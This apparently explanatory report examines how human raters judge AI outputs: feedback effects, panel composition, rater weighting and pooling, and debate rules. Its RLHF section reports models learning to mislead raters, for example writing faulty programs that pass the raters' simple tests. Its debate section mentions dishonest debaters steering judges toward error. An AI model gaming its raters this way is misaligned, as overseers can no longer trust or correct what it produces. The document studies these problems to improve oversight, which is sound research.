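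Raters also need to find out when they have been wrong. In one experiment, 420 students each had five conversations with an AI. In the last one, the AI argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who were told after each earlier conversation whether the AI had been right, it persuaded 21 percent if it had been wrong all four times and 67 percent if it had been right all four times. Without feedback, it persuaded 48 percent and 38 percent respectively, and the difference wasn't significant. Feedback taught students to distrust an AI that had been wrong, but it also made them easier to mislead when the AI had been right before.

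### Training a model on raters' approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects raters, using two small models that are now long out of date.

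Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, and ten programming students had ten minutes to check a program. The table shows how often the raters approved wrong outputs, and what share of them made more errors after the model was trained.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after | Raters who got worse |
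|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, general preferences between AI answers | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Training barely made the outputs more correct, but raters approved more of them. In the first reading experiment, the raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

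The programming reward was a simple audience model. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with a person's verdict at 0.59, close to the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). It also left difficult cases untested, as raters had, and the language model learned to write faulty programs that passed the raters' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

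More than a quarter of the raters in the first experiment did not get worse. They may have been better at spotting bad arguments, or lucky. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability, but they say someone should.

### An example with two kinds of rater

Suppose a panel has strict raters, who approve a certain wrong answer 20 percent of the time, and lenient raters, who approve it 50 percent of the time. With equal numbers of each, the panel approves the answer 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 percent of the time. The rate falls to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23 percent if 90 percent of the raters are strict, and rises to 47 percent if 90 percent are lenient.

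The answers the panel rewards also depend on how often it approves the right one. Suppose the right answer is hard to follow, and both groups approve it 40 percent of the time.

| Strict to lenient | Wrong answer approved | Right answer approved | Answer rewarded more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90:10 | 23% | 40% | Right |
| 50:50 | 35% | 40% | Right |
| 10:90 | 47% | 40% | Wrong |

Once more than two thirds of the panel are lenient, training favors the wrong answer, even though nobody has changed how they judge.

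Hiring strict raters may not help developers, because those raters may be strict about right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose strict raters approve the right answer only 25 percent of the time, and lenient raters approve it 70 percent of the time. The 90:10 panel then approves the right answer 29.5 percent of the time and the wrong one 23 percent, a gap of 6.5 points. The 10:90 panel approves them 65.5 and 47 percent of the time, a gap of 18.5 points, so it gives the model a clearer signal.

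A developer therefore needs to know how much more often a group accepts right answers than wrong ones. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, skeptics ended up with the adviser's answer 82 percent of the time when it was right and 53 percent when it was wrong, a gap of 29 points. The gap was 15 points for mainstream judges.

### Selecting, weighting and pooling raters

UK AISI asks in its agenda whether developers could correct for raters' limitations by giving more weight to confident judgments, pooling several people's answers, or letting raters talk to one another first. It also asks whether more time or help from AI would make raters more accurate.

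Weighting raters' answers by their stated confidence seems to work poorly for difficult questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 45 percent of the first answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong, so the figure would be lower for ordinary questions, but developers most need help with difficult ones. UK AISI also suggests giving less weight to raters whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. Developers could identify these raters by mixing in questions with known answers, which would also let them give raters feedback.

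Pooling raters' judgments helps only if raters are more likely to be right than wrong and don't all make the same mistakes. If three raters judge independently and each has a 20 percent chance of approving a wrong answer, the chance that a majority approves it is about 10 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the majority's chance is also 50 percent. At 65 percent, the rate in Wen and colleagues' first reading experiment after training, the majority's chance rises to 72 percent. Raters who read the same persuasive argument are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so adding more of them may help less than these figures suggest.

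Mixing raters with different beliefs could make their mistakes less similar. After the debates, mainstream and skeptical judges were about equally accurate, so a mixed panel would be more accurate than a panel of either group alone only if the two groups misjudged different claims. Rahman and colleagues don't report whether they did, but anyone with their data could check.

A developer who selects raters for their beliefs is arguably building those beliefs into the model. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's appeal to the quality of the minds an argument convinces had the same problem. Selecting raters this way may also make their judgments less accurate. A developer choosing people to judge claims about COVID-19 would probably have preferred those with mainstream views, but in Rahman and colleagues' results, those judges were less accurate than the skeptics when they had a single adviser.

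Selecting raters by their accuracy on questions with known answers is easier to defend, since anyone can inspect the questions and dispute the answers. Whoever decides which questions to include and which experts to believe still influences which raters are selected. The method also assumes that people who judge well when the answer is known will judge well when it isn't. That is plausible when both sets of questions are about physics, but much less so when raters are tested on physics and then judge arguments about public policy. Questions of value may have no right answer, and in that case a developer who picks raters for their "accuracy" is picking people who agree with the answers the developer chose.

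### Designing for judges who make mistakes

Developers could also accept that some judgments will be wrong and try to limit their effect. UK AISI's alignment team is looking for debate rules that work even if people are systematically wrong about a small, unknown share of questions. Suppose a debate about whether a bridge is safe breaks down into 100 smaller questions for human judges, and the designers assume that up to two of the answers may be wrong. If changing one or two answers could reverse the verdict, the system should report the verdict as uncertain. The designers then don't need to work out which judges are biased, but they still have to assume a limit on how often people are wrong. The team also wants to stop a dishonest debater from steering the debate toward the questions that people get wrong.

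*Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a project that planned to release a first version in September 2026, aims to measure how the structure and presentation of a debate bias its judges. It generates debates that vary in both, giving the same advantage first to one side and then to the other. If a debater wins 60 percent of the time with the more confident tone and 40 percent when the opponent has it, the tone adds 20 percentage points to the win rate, whatever the merits of the case. The planned dataset would also record the evidence debaters used and the judges' reasons for their verdicts.

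Tone might move half of the judges by 40 points and the rest not at all. A developer who knew which judges it swayed could give their verdicts less weight or show them transcripts rewritten in a neutral tone. To identify those judges, the researchers would have to run the swap on enough debates per judge to estimate each one's bias.
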